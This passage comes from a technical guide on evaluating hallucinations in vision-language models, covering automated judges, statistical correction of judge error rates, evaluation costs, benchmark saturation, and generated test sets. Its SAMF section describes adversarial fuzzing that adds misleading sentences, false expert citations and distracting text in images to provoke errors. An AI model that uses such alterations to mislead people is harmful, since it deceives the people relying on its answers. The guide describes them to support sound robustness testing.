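| Answerable: wrong | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answers and refusals | 70% | 20% | 76% |

Model Y never hallucinates but is useless. Z has the highest combined accuracy and makes 8 false statements, compared with X's 30, but it declines to answer 16 questions that X attempts. Z is probably the better choice if a doctor reviews every declined case. X may be more useful for someone who has nobody else to ask and can easily check the answers.

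## Choosing an automatic judge and measuring its errors

Most of the methods described so far depend on a judge. If the judge overlooks a misread bar in a chart, the scores calculated from its verdicts won't include that error. An evaluator therefore has to choose a suitable judge, measure how often it is wrong, and allow for those errors in the results.

### What to show the judge

A judge can examine the image or compare the response with a written reference. A judge that sees the image can check statements that no reference covers, such as the colour of the bars in the sales chart, but it may misread the chart just as the tested model did. A judge that receives only text, such as MM-THEBench's, can't detect errors that its reference doesn't cover.

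An evaluator can also supply both. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, tested all four combinations of image and reference answer. Their judges looked for unsafe advice, not hallucinations, but the task also required them to relate a text to an image. Two people rated 400 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how well two judges found the responses that people considered unsafe:

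| Judge | Image | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a reference, both judges missed about two-thirds or more of the unsafe responses, even with the image. The reference raised recall in every case. For Gemini, the image mainly improved precision. GPT-4o with a reference found the most unsafe responses, but seven in ten of its flags were wrong. It penalised safe but curt answers, such as a plain "No", because they differed from the detailed reference. A judge that compares reasoning chains with a reference could likewise mark a brief or unusual chain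 as false.

How much a reference answer helps the judge also depends on the type of error. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied answers about satellite and aerial images. It compared the share of answers that a judge, Qwen-VL-Max, rated free of hallucinations with the share that experts did. Averaged over seven models, the relative difference was about 11% with a reference answer and 12% without one. For questions about the image as a whole, such as its resolution, the difference was 19% with a reference and 59% without. Asking the judge to reason step by step, with the reference available, reduced the overall difference to 6%.

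### A general or a trained judge

A general model needs only a prompt, while a trained judge needs labelled examples but can be small enough to run locally. *RSHallu* also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to check answers without a reference. It processed the benchmark in 266 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 3,601 seconds for Qwen-VL-Max over the internet.

The trained checker overstated the share of hallucination-free answers for all seven models, by 6 to 24 percentage points. For GeoChat, the share was 44% according to experts, 40% according to Qwen-VL-Max and 69% according to the trained checker. The checker was 87% accurate on its validation set, but Qwen-VL-Max had written the false answers in that set, and the models' real errors may have been harder to spot.

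Training a judge can work better with labels for errors that models made themselves. OmniDetect, which was trained on such labels, matched GPT-6.1-sol on HalluWord. A trained judge is therefore a reasonable choice for a large, stable task if the evaluator tests it on output from the models it will judge.

### One judge or several

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of errors and wrongly flag 3% of correct statements. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 22% of errors and wrongly flags 0.3% of correct statements. Voting doesn't help when all three judges make the same mistake, such as misreading the same blurred digit.

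In Noe and colleagues' results, two automatic judges both overrated GPT-5's responses. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o scored them 0.85 points higher than people did, and Gemini 0.90 points higher. Averaging the two judges' scores would hardly change the error.

Using judges from different developers at least shows whether a result depends on one particular judge. This check is especially useful when a judge grades models from its own family. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to grade 25 models' answers to 522 visual questions against human-written rubrics. Six of the models, including Claude Opus 5 itself, came from Anthropic, the judge's developer.

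### Missed details, fluent text and related models

Automatic judges often miss visual details. *VIABLE* (2026) tests seven judges on answers meant to help people with impaired vision. Three small open models correctly judged only 15% to 23% of the cases with one inserted error, and they found both errors in fewer than 3% of the cases with two.

Larger models also remain below human level. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that the strongest model on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a 2026 benchmark for multimodal judges, scores 75% to 80%, while people score over 90%. On HalluWord, the best detectors have an F1 of about 70%.

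Judges can also give too much weight to the text. Khanbayov and Kurban cite research in which judges preferred the more informative of two answers even when the image contradicted it. In *VIABLE*'s test of length bias, MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the longer answer in 80.3% of cases and the correct one in 3.5%. Cai, Wang and colleagues found with 14 models that plausible explanations can also sway multimodal judges (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026).

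Judges may also favour models from their own family. Noe and colleagues see this in GPT-4o, which overrated GPT-5 more than it overrated any other model. But Gemini overrated GPT-5 slightly more than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o also overrated another developer's model by 0.71 points. Part of the pattern may arise because GPT-4o marks down curt answers, which would favour any model that writes in detail. An evaluator can test for favouritism by comparing how far judges from different families depart from human scores for the same model.

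### GroundJudge: does the verdict depend on the image?

Khanbayov and Kurban built GroundJudge to test whether a judge uses the image. They start with a correct reasoning chain and make one statement about the image false. Then they edit the image to make that statement true. In the sales chart, the altered chain might put the north bar at 47 instead of 42, and the edited chart would show it at 47. A judge that reads the chart should reject the altered chain with the original image and accept it with the edited one.

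The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) measures whether the verdict follows the edit. Saving an image again can also change a verdict, even if the content stays the same, so the score subtracts those changes:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after the image is only saved again

If 40% of verdicts change after the edit and 5% after resaving, the VGS is 0.35. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1.

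The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) uses only the original image:

GEDR = share of cases in which the judge scores the correct chain above the altered one

A judge that uses the image can still get a low VGS. Suppose a judge correctly reads the original bar as 42 but fails to detect that the edited bar is taller. It rejects the altered chain with both charts, so its verdict doesn't change. A judge that ignores the chart also gives the same verdict both times, so VGS can't distinguish between the two judges.

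GEDR can, because the wording is meant to give no clue as to which chain is false. Without using the image, a judge would prefer the correct chain at most half the time, and less often if it gives many ties. A GEDR clearly above 0.5 therefore shows that it uses the image. Under some assumptions, the two scores also give the share of edits that a judge misses although it could read the original:

missed edits = GEDR − VGS − share of verdicts that change after resaving

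For LLaVA-OneVision on chart questions, this is 0.65 − 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.41. The formula assumes that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. This assumption fails for yes-or-no attributes, where any misreading gives the false value, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to two of the four datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista.

The researchers tested nine judges on 100 questions from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA:

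| Judge | VGS, ChartQA | GEDR, ChartQA | VGS, HallusionBench | GEDR, HallusionBench | Mean VGS, all four | Mean GEDR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
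| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge, did best on both measures. VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained to score reasoning steps, came second, ahead of larger general models. The averages give the 16 MathVista questions the same weight as the 104 from HallusionBench, so small differences between judges mean little. For GPT-4o on MathVista, the 95% interval for VGS runs from −0.19 to 0.44.

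VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 although GEDR was above 0.5. Khanbayov and Kurban call these false alarms, because someone who looked only at VGS might discard a judge that does use the image. They report no intervals for GEDR, but the samples are so small that only two of the six GEDR values are clearly above 0.5: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (0.71) and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA (1.00).

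Llama did detect the edit, since its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but its scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting a chain, so its verdicts rarely changed. This also shows a limit of GEDR. A judge that gives the correct chain 9 points and the altered one 8 passes the test, but it will accept both chains if it accepts everything above 5. In most evaluations, the judge is given only one chain and has no correct version to compare it with.

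There is also little direct evidence that judges fail because the edits are hard to see. If that were the cause, judges should follow large edits more often than small ones. Khanbayov and Kurban varied how far the bars moved, and three of the four judges they tested didn't follow larger edits more often.

Neither score predicted how often a judge would choose a wrong chain from a set of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest GEDR on ChartQA but chose a visually wrong chain least often, in 11% of cases, compared with 42% for VisualPRM-8B. GroundJudge can therefore help rule out a judge that doesn't use the image, but it can't replace a test on the task the judge will perform.

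### Checking the judge against people

A test of the judge starts with a random sample of output from the model being evaluated. The sample has to include text that the judge didn't flag, because otherwise the test can't show how many errors the judge missed. At least two people should label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The agreement between human raters gives a standard for the judge. The judge that Jang and colleagues used for medical explanations met this standard on three blind samples of 100 to 150 items each. The judges in Noe and colleagues' study fell short of it. Their kappa with human ratings was 0.20 to 0.30 without a reference and 0.45 to 0.55 with one, compared with 0.68 between the two human raters.

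Automatic judges have to be compared with people under the same conditions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares five judges with a matched human baseline on software tasks, and the judges fall significantly below it in nearly every comparison. An overall score gives disputed items the same weight as clear ones, so it also depends on how many of each the sample contains.

The agreement also has to be corrected for chance, for example with Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that produce several kinds of output, reports a pi of only 0.41, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 70%.

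Other evaluations compare rankings or totals. *PixelBench* (2026) has GPT-6 Astra score pixel art from 0 to 100 and measures how closely its ranking matches human rankings. This suits a leaderboard, but a judge can rank models correctly while flagging twice as many errors as there are. *RSHallu* compares the judge's totals with the experts' totals, which can match even when the judge makes mistakes, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. The experts also assessed only 300 answers per model, while the judge assessed all 2,023.

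To correct an error rate, an evaluator needs two figures from the human-labelled sample. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real errors that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, reports both for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of the 94 different ones (specificity 0.968). The researchers used these figures to correct GPT-5.4's results on 65,704 pairs.

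### Correcting the error rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, much like the detector in the earlier example of a 1,000-word chain. The table shows what happens when it checks 10,000 words, first with 8.5% of them false, as in HalluWord, and then with 1%:

| | 8.5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| False words | 850 | 100 |
| False words flagged | 595 | 70 |
| Correct words flagged | 275 | 297 |
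| Flagged rate | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 81% |

In the first case, the flagged rate almost equals the true rate, but only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. In the second, the flagged rate is almost four times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978:

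true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second case, this gives (0.0367 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0067 ÷ 0.67, or 1%. For the first, it gives 8.5%. The formula subtracts the flags expected if every word were correct, then scales up the rest because the judge misses some errors.

The correction applies to the rate and doesn't show which flags are wrong. It also requires several conditions:

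- The judge has to be better than chance, so that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be the same on the labelled sample as on the text being evaluated. The share of errors can differ, so an evaluator may include extra errors in the sample, but they have to be equally hard to find. Inserted errors are often easier.
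- The labelled sample and the evaluated text have to be independent of each other, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).
- The human labels have to be correct. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth, but annotators often disagree about hallucinations.

Small mistakes in estimating specificity matter most when errors are rare. If the evaluator in the second case put specificity at 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.5% instead of 1%. If specificity were kept at 0.97 and the judge happened to flag only 2% of the words, the formula would give a negative rate, which an evaluator would report as zero.

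### Confidence intervals and prediction-powered inference

A corrected rate needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample as well as in the evaluated text. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance:

variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ number of judged items
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of labelled correct items
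- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of labelled errors

The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Judging more text reduces only A, so uncertainty from the labelled sample remains. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones. The 95% intervals around the corrected rate contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never did, except where its two kinds of error cancelled out.

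An evaluator could estimate the error rate directly from the same human labels, without the judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two text answers, this would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined.

Prediction-powered inference combines both sources. It starts with the human estimate and adjusts it if the judge flags more or less in the full text than in the labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this version:

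estimate = error rate in the human labels + λ × (flagged rate in the full text − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The evaluator chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find errors in 8.0% of a labelled sample, and the judge flags 8.5% of that sample and 8.7% of the full text. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 8.0 + (8.7 − 8.5) = 8.2%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero, so the estimate stays almost the same as the human one.

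The next table compares the methods for the example judge, assuming that it checks 10,000 words and people label 400 randomly chosen ones. The figures are approximate half-widths of a 95% interval, in percentage points:

| True error rate | Human labels only | Corrected judge rate | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | ±2.7 | ±3.2 | ±2.1 |
| 1% | ±1.0 | ±2.6 | ±0.9 |

The combined method is the most precise in both cases, although at 1% the judge adds very little. These figures also overstate the precision, because they treat words as independent. One misreading can make several words in a response false, so an evaluator should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole responses. The peer-review study similarly resampled whole papers.

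### Reusing the labels for another model

The simple correction can require less labelling than prediction-powered inference, which generally needs labelled output from each model. The correction uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so an evaluator can in principle estimate these from one labelled sample and reuse them for many models.

Reusing a judge's measured sensitivity and specificity for another model is risky, because the judge may identify one model's errors more accurately than another's. Suppose two models both get 5% of their words wrong, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 for both. Its specificity is 0.97 for the first model but 0.95 for the second, perhaps because the second writes in an unusual style. The judge flags 6.4% of the first model's words and 8.3% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both rates with the first model's sensitivity and specificity,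 the results are 5.0% and 7.8%, although the models are equally accurate.

Fiedler found a larger failure of this kind with text questions, when two judges assessed biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Gemma 4 31B, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.53 on Qwen's. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both answering models could make the more accurate one appear worse, with an interval that excluded a tie.

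Fiedler therefore recommends calculating the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. If the values clearly differ, the models need separate corrections. If they are low, switching formulas is often not enough, and the evaluator should treat every estimate from that judge with more caution. Even similar values don't fully justify using the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, especially when the models' error rates are close, because a small remaining bias can then determine which model appears better.

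## Keeping the evaluation affordable and up to date

A team can have people read every reasoning chain when it tests one model once, but not when it tests a new model every few weeks. An evaluation scales if each response costs little to judge, a new model requires only a few hours of human work, and the questions still distinguish good models from bad ones a year later.

### Counting the judge calls

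Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses of 50 claims each. A judge that checks every claim separately needs 50,000 calls, and each call has to include the image again. Checking ten claims from the same response per call reduces the total to 5,000, and checking all 50 together reduces it to 1,000.

Screening also saves calls. A cheap detector examines every claim and sends only the suspicious ones to the judge. Suppose 5% of 50,000 claims are false, and the detector flags 70% of the false claims and 3% of the correct ones. The judge then receives 3,175 claims, of which 1,750 are false and 1,425 are correct.

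The table assumes 1,000 tokens for the image, 500 for the instructions and 30 for each claim. The price of $2 per million input tokens is only an example.

| Method | Judge calls | Input tokens | Cost | False claims the judge never receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately | 50,000 | 76.5 million | $153 | 0 |
| Ten claims per call | 5,000 | 9.0 million | $18 | 0 |
| All 50 claims per call | 1,000 | 3.0 million | $6 | 0 |
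| Screening, then each flagged claim separately | 3,175 | 4.9 million | $10 | 750 of 2,500 |

Splitting the responses into claims takes another 1,000 calls in every case. The table also leaves out the judge's output, which can cost more than the input if the judge reasons at length about each claim.

In this example, putting all 50 claims in one call is cheaper than screening, and the judge still receives every claim. But the judge may check a long list less accurately, so an evaluator should have it judge a few hundred claims both ways and compare the verdicts. Screening makes more sense when each check is expensive, such as when it involves a web search.

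A more sensitive detector misses fewer false claims but sends more claims to the judge, which reduces the savings. If 2,500 of 50,000 claims are false, a detector that finds 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones misses only 125 false claims, but the judge has to check 11,875 claims.

### What a real checker missed

In the satellite-image study by Zhou and colleagues, the large online judge averaged 1.78 seconds per answer and the small trained checker 0.13 seconds. At those speeds, 50,000 separate checks would take about 25 hours with the large judge and less than two with the small checker. Screening all 50,000 with the small checker and sending 3,175 claims to the large judge would take about three and a half hours. Sending requests in parallel would shorten the large judge's time, while step-by-step reasoning, which these timings don't include, would lengthen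 it.

The small checker would miss many errors, though. Experts found hallucinations in about 32% of the answers they checked from Qwen2-VL, but the checker flagged only 13% of that model's answers. Even if every flag was right, it missed about 60% of the hallucinated answers. By the same calculation, it missed at least 18% for another model, LHRS-Bot-Nova. These figures are approximate, because the experts assessed only 300 answers per model and counted unclear cases as half right. The checker is itself a trained version of Qwen2-VL, so it may make the same mistakes as that model.

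The checker also did badly on questions about the image as a whole, such as its resolution. It flagged 15% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to these questions, whereas experts rejected 62% of the answers in their small sample. Only 84 of the checker's 13,994 training examples were of this type. Automatic screening can therefore understate a model's errors when they are of a type that was rare in the detector's training data.

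To estimate how many false claims a detector misses, people have to label a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. In the example with 50,000 claims, the detector leaves 46,825 unflagged. If people label 400 of these and find six false ones, they would estimate that 1.5% of all unflagged claims are false, or about 700. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,500.

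A small local judge also stays the same as long as the evaluator keeps its weights. A provider can change or withdraw a commercial judge, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation exactly. Yin and colleagues designed their image-description benchmark, GIFT, to run without GPT-4 because relying on such judges limits how far a benchmark can scale.

### Where human work is most useful

According to Chen and colleagues, automatic detection reduces the reliance on costly human annotation. The work that remains falls into three parts:

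- **Checking references.** People do this once per question, and every later model benefits. The references for MM-THEBench took about 120 hours, which is less than nine hours for each of the 14 models in the original comparison.
- **Settling disagreements.** When two models label the same text, people can concentrate on the cases where the labels differ. For HalluWord, this left about a sixth of the responses for human review.
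- **Labelling a random sample of each new model's output.** If two people each label 400 claims at one minute per claim, a new model takes about 13 hours of work.

Reviewing a random sample lets people find errors that both judges missed, which they can't do by reviewing only the disagreements. The sample still looks like the easiest one to cut, since most of its claims are correct and both judges agree on them.

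Suppose two judges check 10,000 claims, 500 of them false, and each judge misses 150 of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about 45 of the same claims. If the same blurred digits mislead both judges, they might both miss 100. People who review only the disagreements can correct every error that one judge missed, but they never see the 100 that both missed, so the measured error rate is 4% instead of 5%. Checking a random sample of all the claims can reveal this gap because the sample includes claims on which the judges agreed.

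Selected cases are still useful for studying rare errors. Vázquez and colleagues point out that random output contains few examples of them, but that using a judge to preselect cases makes the data depend on the judge's reliability. Errors written by people, like those Mickus and colleagues collected, are one way to get more examples. An evaluator can add selected cases to the random sample, but should calculate error rates from the random part alone or weight each case by its chance of selection.

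### Whether the older tests still work

A test is saturated when good models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *FREAK*, Yin and colleagues describe POPE and AMBER as nearly saturated, which they attribute to easy questions and the yes-or-no format. They add that models may have been trained on the images.

*SHIELD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, averaged 79.1% accuracy on a version of POPE that uses another image collection. That leaves less room for improvement than it seems, because POPE's answer key contains errors. Judging by Neuhaus and Hein's corrections, a model that made no mistakes on the original images would score at most about 94.5%, and probably less, since some questions are ambiguous. Among models that score above 90%, the ranking may depend mostly on which ones repeat the key's errors.

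Newer tests built around unusual images vary widely in difficulty. Yin and colleagues list scores of 89.4% for GPT-4o on VLind-Bench, 42.0% for GPT-4.1 on FREAK and 20.3% for o4-mini on VLMBias. In VLMBias, models count things like the legs of a five-legged dog. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score much higher.

Researchers still use the older tests. *SAVAA* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations, reports results on CHAIR, POPE and AMBER. These tests are reasonable for measuring whether a method helps a weaker model, but they provide little information about the best models.

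### SHALE: generating new images and questions

One way to renew a test is to generate it automatically. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHALE*, built more than 30,000 pairs of images and questions this way:

1. Software fills a template with items from lists of objects, attributes and relations, which gives a description such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television".
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, makes a picture from the description.
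3. Two models score how well the picture matches the description. People review it if the average is below 0.85 or the two scores differ too much.
4. Software turns the description into a question, such as what colour the bear is. The description already contains the answer.

SHALE's templates cover 12 types of perception, including colour, count and posture, and six areas of knowledge, such as sport and politics. For the knowledge questions, software extracts facts from Wikipedia summaries and changes key details to create false versions. Checking 30,000 questions by hand would take about 2,700 hours at MM-THEBench's rate of just over five minutes per question, although SHALE's questions are simpler and have no reference chains.

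The filter relies on models that can make mistakes. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the rule about differing scores adds nothing, because two scores that average at least 0.85 can't be more than 0.30 apart. A wrong picture that both models rate highly therefore never reaches a reviewer. Yan and colleagues checked 500 random images from the finished set and found minor flaws in fewer than 5%. That is only about 28 images for each of the 18 categories, so a weak category could have gone unnoticed. Among the perception questions, the tested models scored worst on size and spatial relations, and some of those errors may come from mistakes in the generated images.

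The benchmark also alters its inputs to see what provokes hallucinations. If the picture shows a raccoon, for instance, a misleading sentence before the question may mention a squirrel. The table gives accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, in per cent:

| Input | Average of 21 models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max | InternLM-XComposer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
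| Noise, blur or compression | 84.5 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| Wrong options similar to the right one | 79.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 84.7 |
| Distracting text in the image | 60.0 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| Misleading sentence before the question | 51.0 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 34.9 |
| Distracting text and misleading sentence | 36.9 | 70.8 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The last three models have almost the same accuracy on unaltered inputs, but 50 points separate them on the hardest ones. InternLM-XComposer2 ends up well below the 38.1% expected from guessing, because the misleading sentence steers it towards a particular wrong answer. Yan and colleagues summarise these effects with a resistance rate:

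resistance rate = answers right both before and after the alteration ÷ answers right before it

The average over all alterations is 87% for Gemini, 82% for Qwen-VL-Max and 59% for InternLM-XComposer2.

A model can't have memorised a test made of new images, at least until the test becomes public. When Yan and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell to 40.0% on average, close to guessing. But new images don't make the questions harder. The best model already scored 94.7% on the unaltered questions when the benchmark appeared, and more pictures from the same templates would probably give similar scores. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the templates produce relatively basic scenes. Open-ended questions left more room for improvement, as a judge model rated an average of 69.6% of responses free of hallucinations.

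*FIHA* generates only the detailed questions and answers, which it can create for any existing set of images without human annotation or a language model. VHTest, which *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes, aims for harder cases. It looks for patterns in known hallucinations and has an image generator produce new pictures that fit those patterns.

### SAMF: altering questions to provoke errors

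Zhou and colleagues start from their benchmark, UniHall, and search for alterations that make a particular model hallucinate more. They call the method Self-Adaptive Multimodal Fuzzing (SAMF), after fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find failures.

Some alterations change the text by adding irrelevant context, piling up redundant instructions, complicating the grammar, mentioning a wrong answer only to deny it, or citing an expert. Others change the image by adding stickers, logos or writing around its edges, or by supplying several blurred, rotated or restyled copies with an instruction to use only one. The average prompt becomes about 17 times as long.

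The search treats each type of question separately and uses a fifth of the questions. A candidate combines up to five text alterations and up to five image alterations, each with an intensity from 1 to 5. The reinforcement-learning version works as follows:

1. It creates 1,024 candidates and tries each on four questions.
2. It runs 16 more trials, favouring candidates that have provoked many hallucinations or have had few trials.
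3. It tests the best three on all the questions available for the search and keeps the one with the highest hallucination score.

A simpler version, hill climbing, starts with one random candidate and changes it slightly 16 times, keeping each change that doesn't lower the score.

Zhou and colleagues write that GPT-5.2's Generic Hallucination Rate, measured over all questions, rises from 0.282 to 0.342 under fuzzing. Their detailed results differ slightly and show that 34% isn't the highest rate. The "dynamic" column below appears to use alterations that the search has not adapted to the model. All figures are in per cent:

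| Model | Standard | Dynamic | Hill climbing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0 | – | 48.9 | 51.3 |

Gemini's dynamic result is missing here because the paper's figures for it match Qwen3-VL-8B's reinforcement-learning results in every category, probably through a copying error.

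The search requires many more calls to the tested model than a standard run, which takes 2,170. With the default settings, and if all nine subtypes include both yes-or-no and open-ended questions, the paper's formulas give about 76,000 calls for reinforcement learning and 8,600 for hill climbing. Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was 16.8 times as fast, taking 37 minutes instead of ten and a half hours, but it ran on eight graphics cards and hill climbing on one. In total card time, it was only about twice as fast. Hill climbing should be much cheaper for a commercial model that charges by the call.

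### Whether the right answer stays the same

The higher rates measure hallucination only if the altered questions still have their original answers. Zhou and colleagues intend the alterations to preserve the meaning, but some could change it. In one of their examples, the image shows a blue car. The software changes the brightness, and the question becomes "At dusk, what color is the car?" The expected answer is still blue, but the car may look black if the picture is dark enough. Similarly, a sticker could add an object that the question treats as absent.

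GPT-5.2's results are a reason to check the altered questions. Under reinforcement learning, its hallucination rate rose from 14.5% to 58.0% on questions about whether an object exists, but fell from 85.5% to 22.5% on questions it should decline to answer. Instructions such as "answer only based on visible content" may have made the second group easier by encouraging it to decline. The rise on object questions could come from real confusion or from pictures that no longer match the answer key.

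The search makes this problem worse because it selects alterations that raise the score, whether they mislead the model or make the answer key wrong. Before reporting a rise, an evaluator should have people answer a random sample of the altered questions without seeing the key, and remove the types of alteration that change the correct answer.

### Comparing models on an adapted test

Because SAMF adapts its alterations to each model, GPT-5.2's 38.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's 51.3% come from different tests. The gap may partly show how well each search went. Here is an invented example with two models:

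| Model | Rate on questions adapted to A | Rate on questions adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 32% |
| B | 43% | 40% |

If each model takes only the test adapted to it, A looks worse than B, with 45% against 40%, because the search for B found weaker alterations. On both tests together, B is worse, with 41.5% against 38.5%.

An adapted test is useful for diagnosing one model's failures. To rank models, an evaluator should pool the alterations from several searches and give every model the same questions. The final scores should leave out the questions used in the search, since the alterations may suit those questions better than others. Whenever the test changes, running a few older models on the new version shows whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

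### The cost of video

Video multiplies the input. A one-minute clip at one frame per second contains 60 images, so at 1,000 tokens per frame it takes 60,000 tokens. With the same 1,000 responses and the same illustrative price as before, the costs become:

| Method | Cost with one image | Cost with a one-minute clip |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately | $153 | $6,053 |
| Ten claims per call | $18 | $608 |
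| All 50 claims per call | $6 | $124 |

Models that compress frames into fewer tokens cost less. An evaluator can also sample fewer frames, but sampling one frame every four seconds misses a one-second event three times out of four. Sending only the relevant part of the clip works for a claim such as "the man picks up the cup", but checking "the man never picks up the cup" requires the whole clip.

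Human labelling gets slower too. If 400 claims come from 400 one-minute clips, two people need more than 13 hours in total to watch every clip once. Generating new tests is also harder, because the generator has to keep the bear brown and in front of the television in every frame, and the filter has to check that it did. At the same price, a SAMF search with 76,000 calls would cost about $9,200 for one-minute clips, compared with about $230 for single images, before the alterations lengthen the prompts or add copies.
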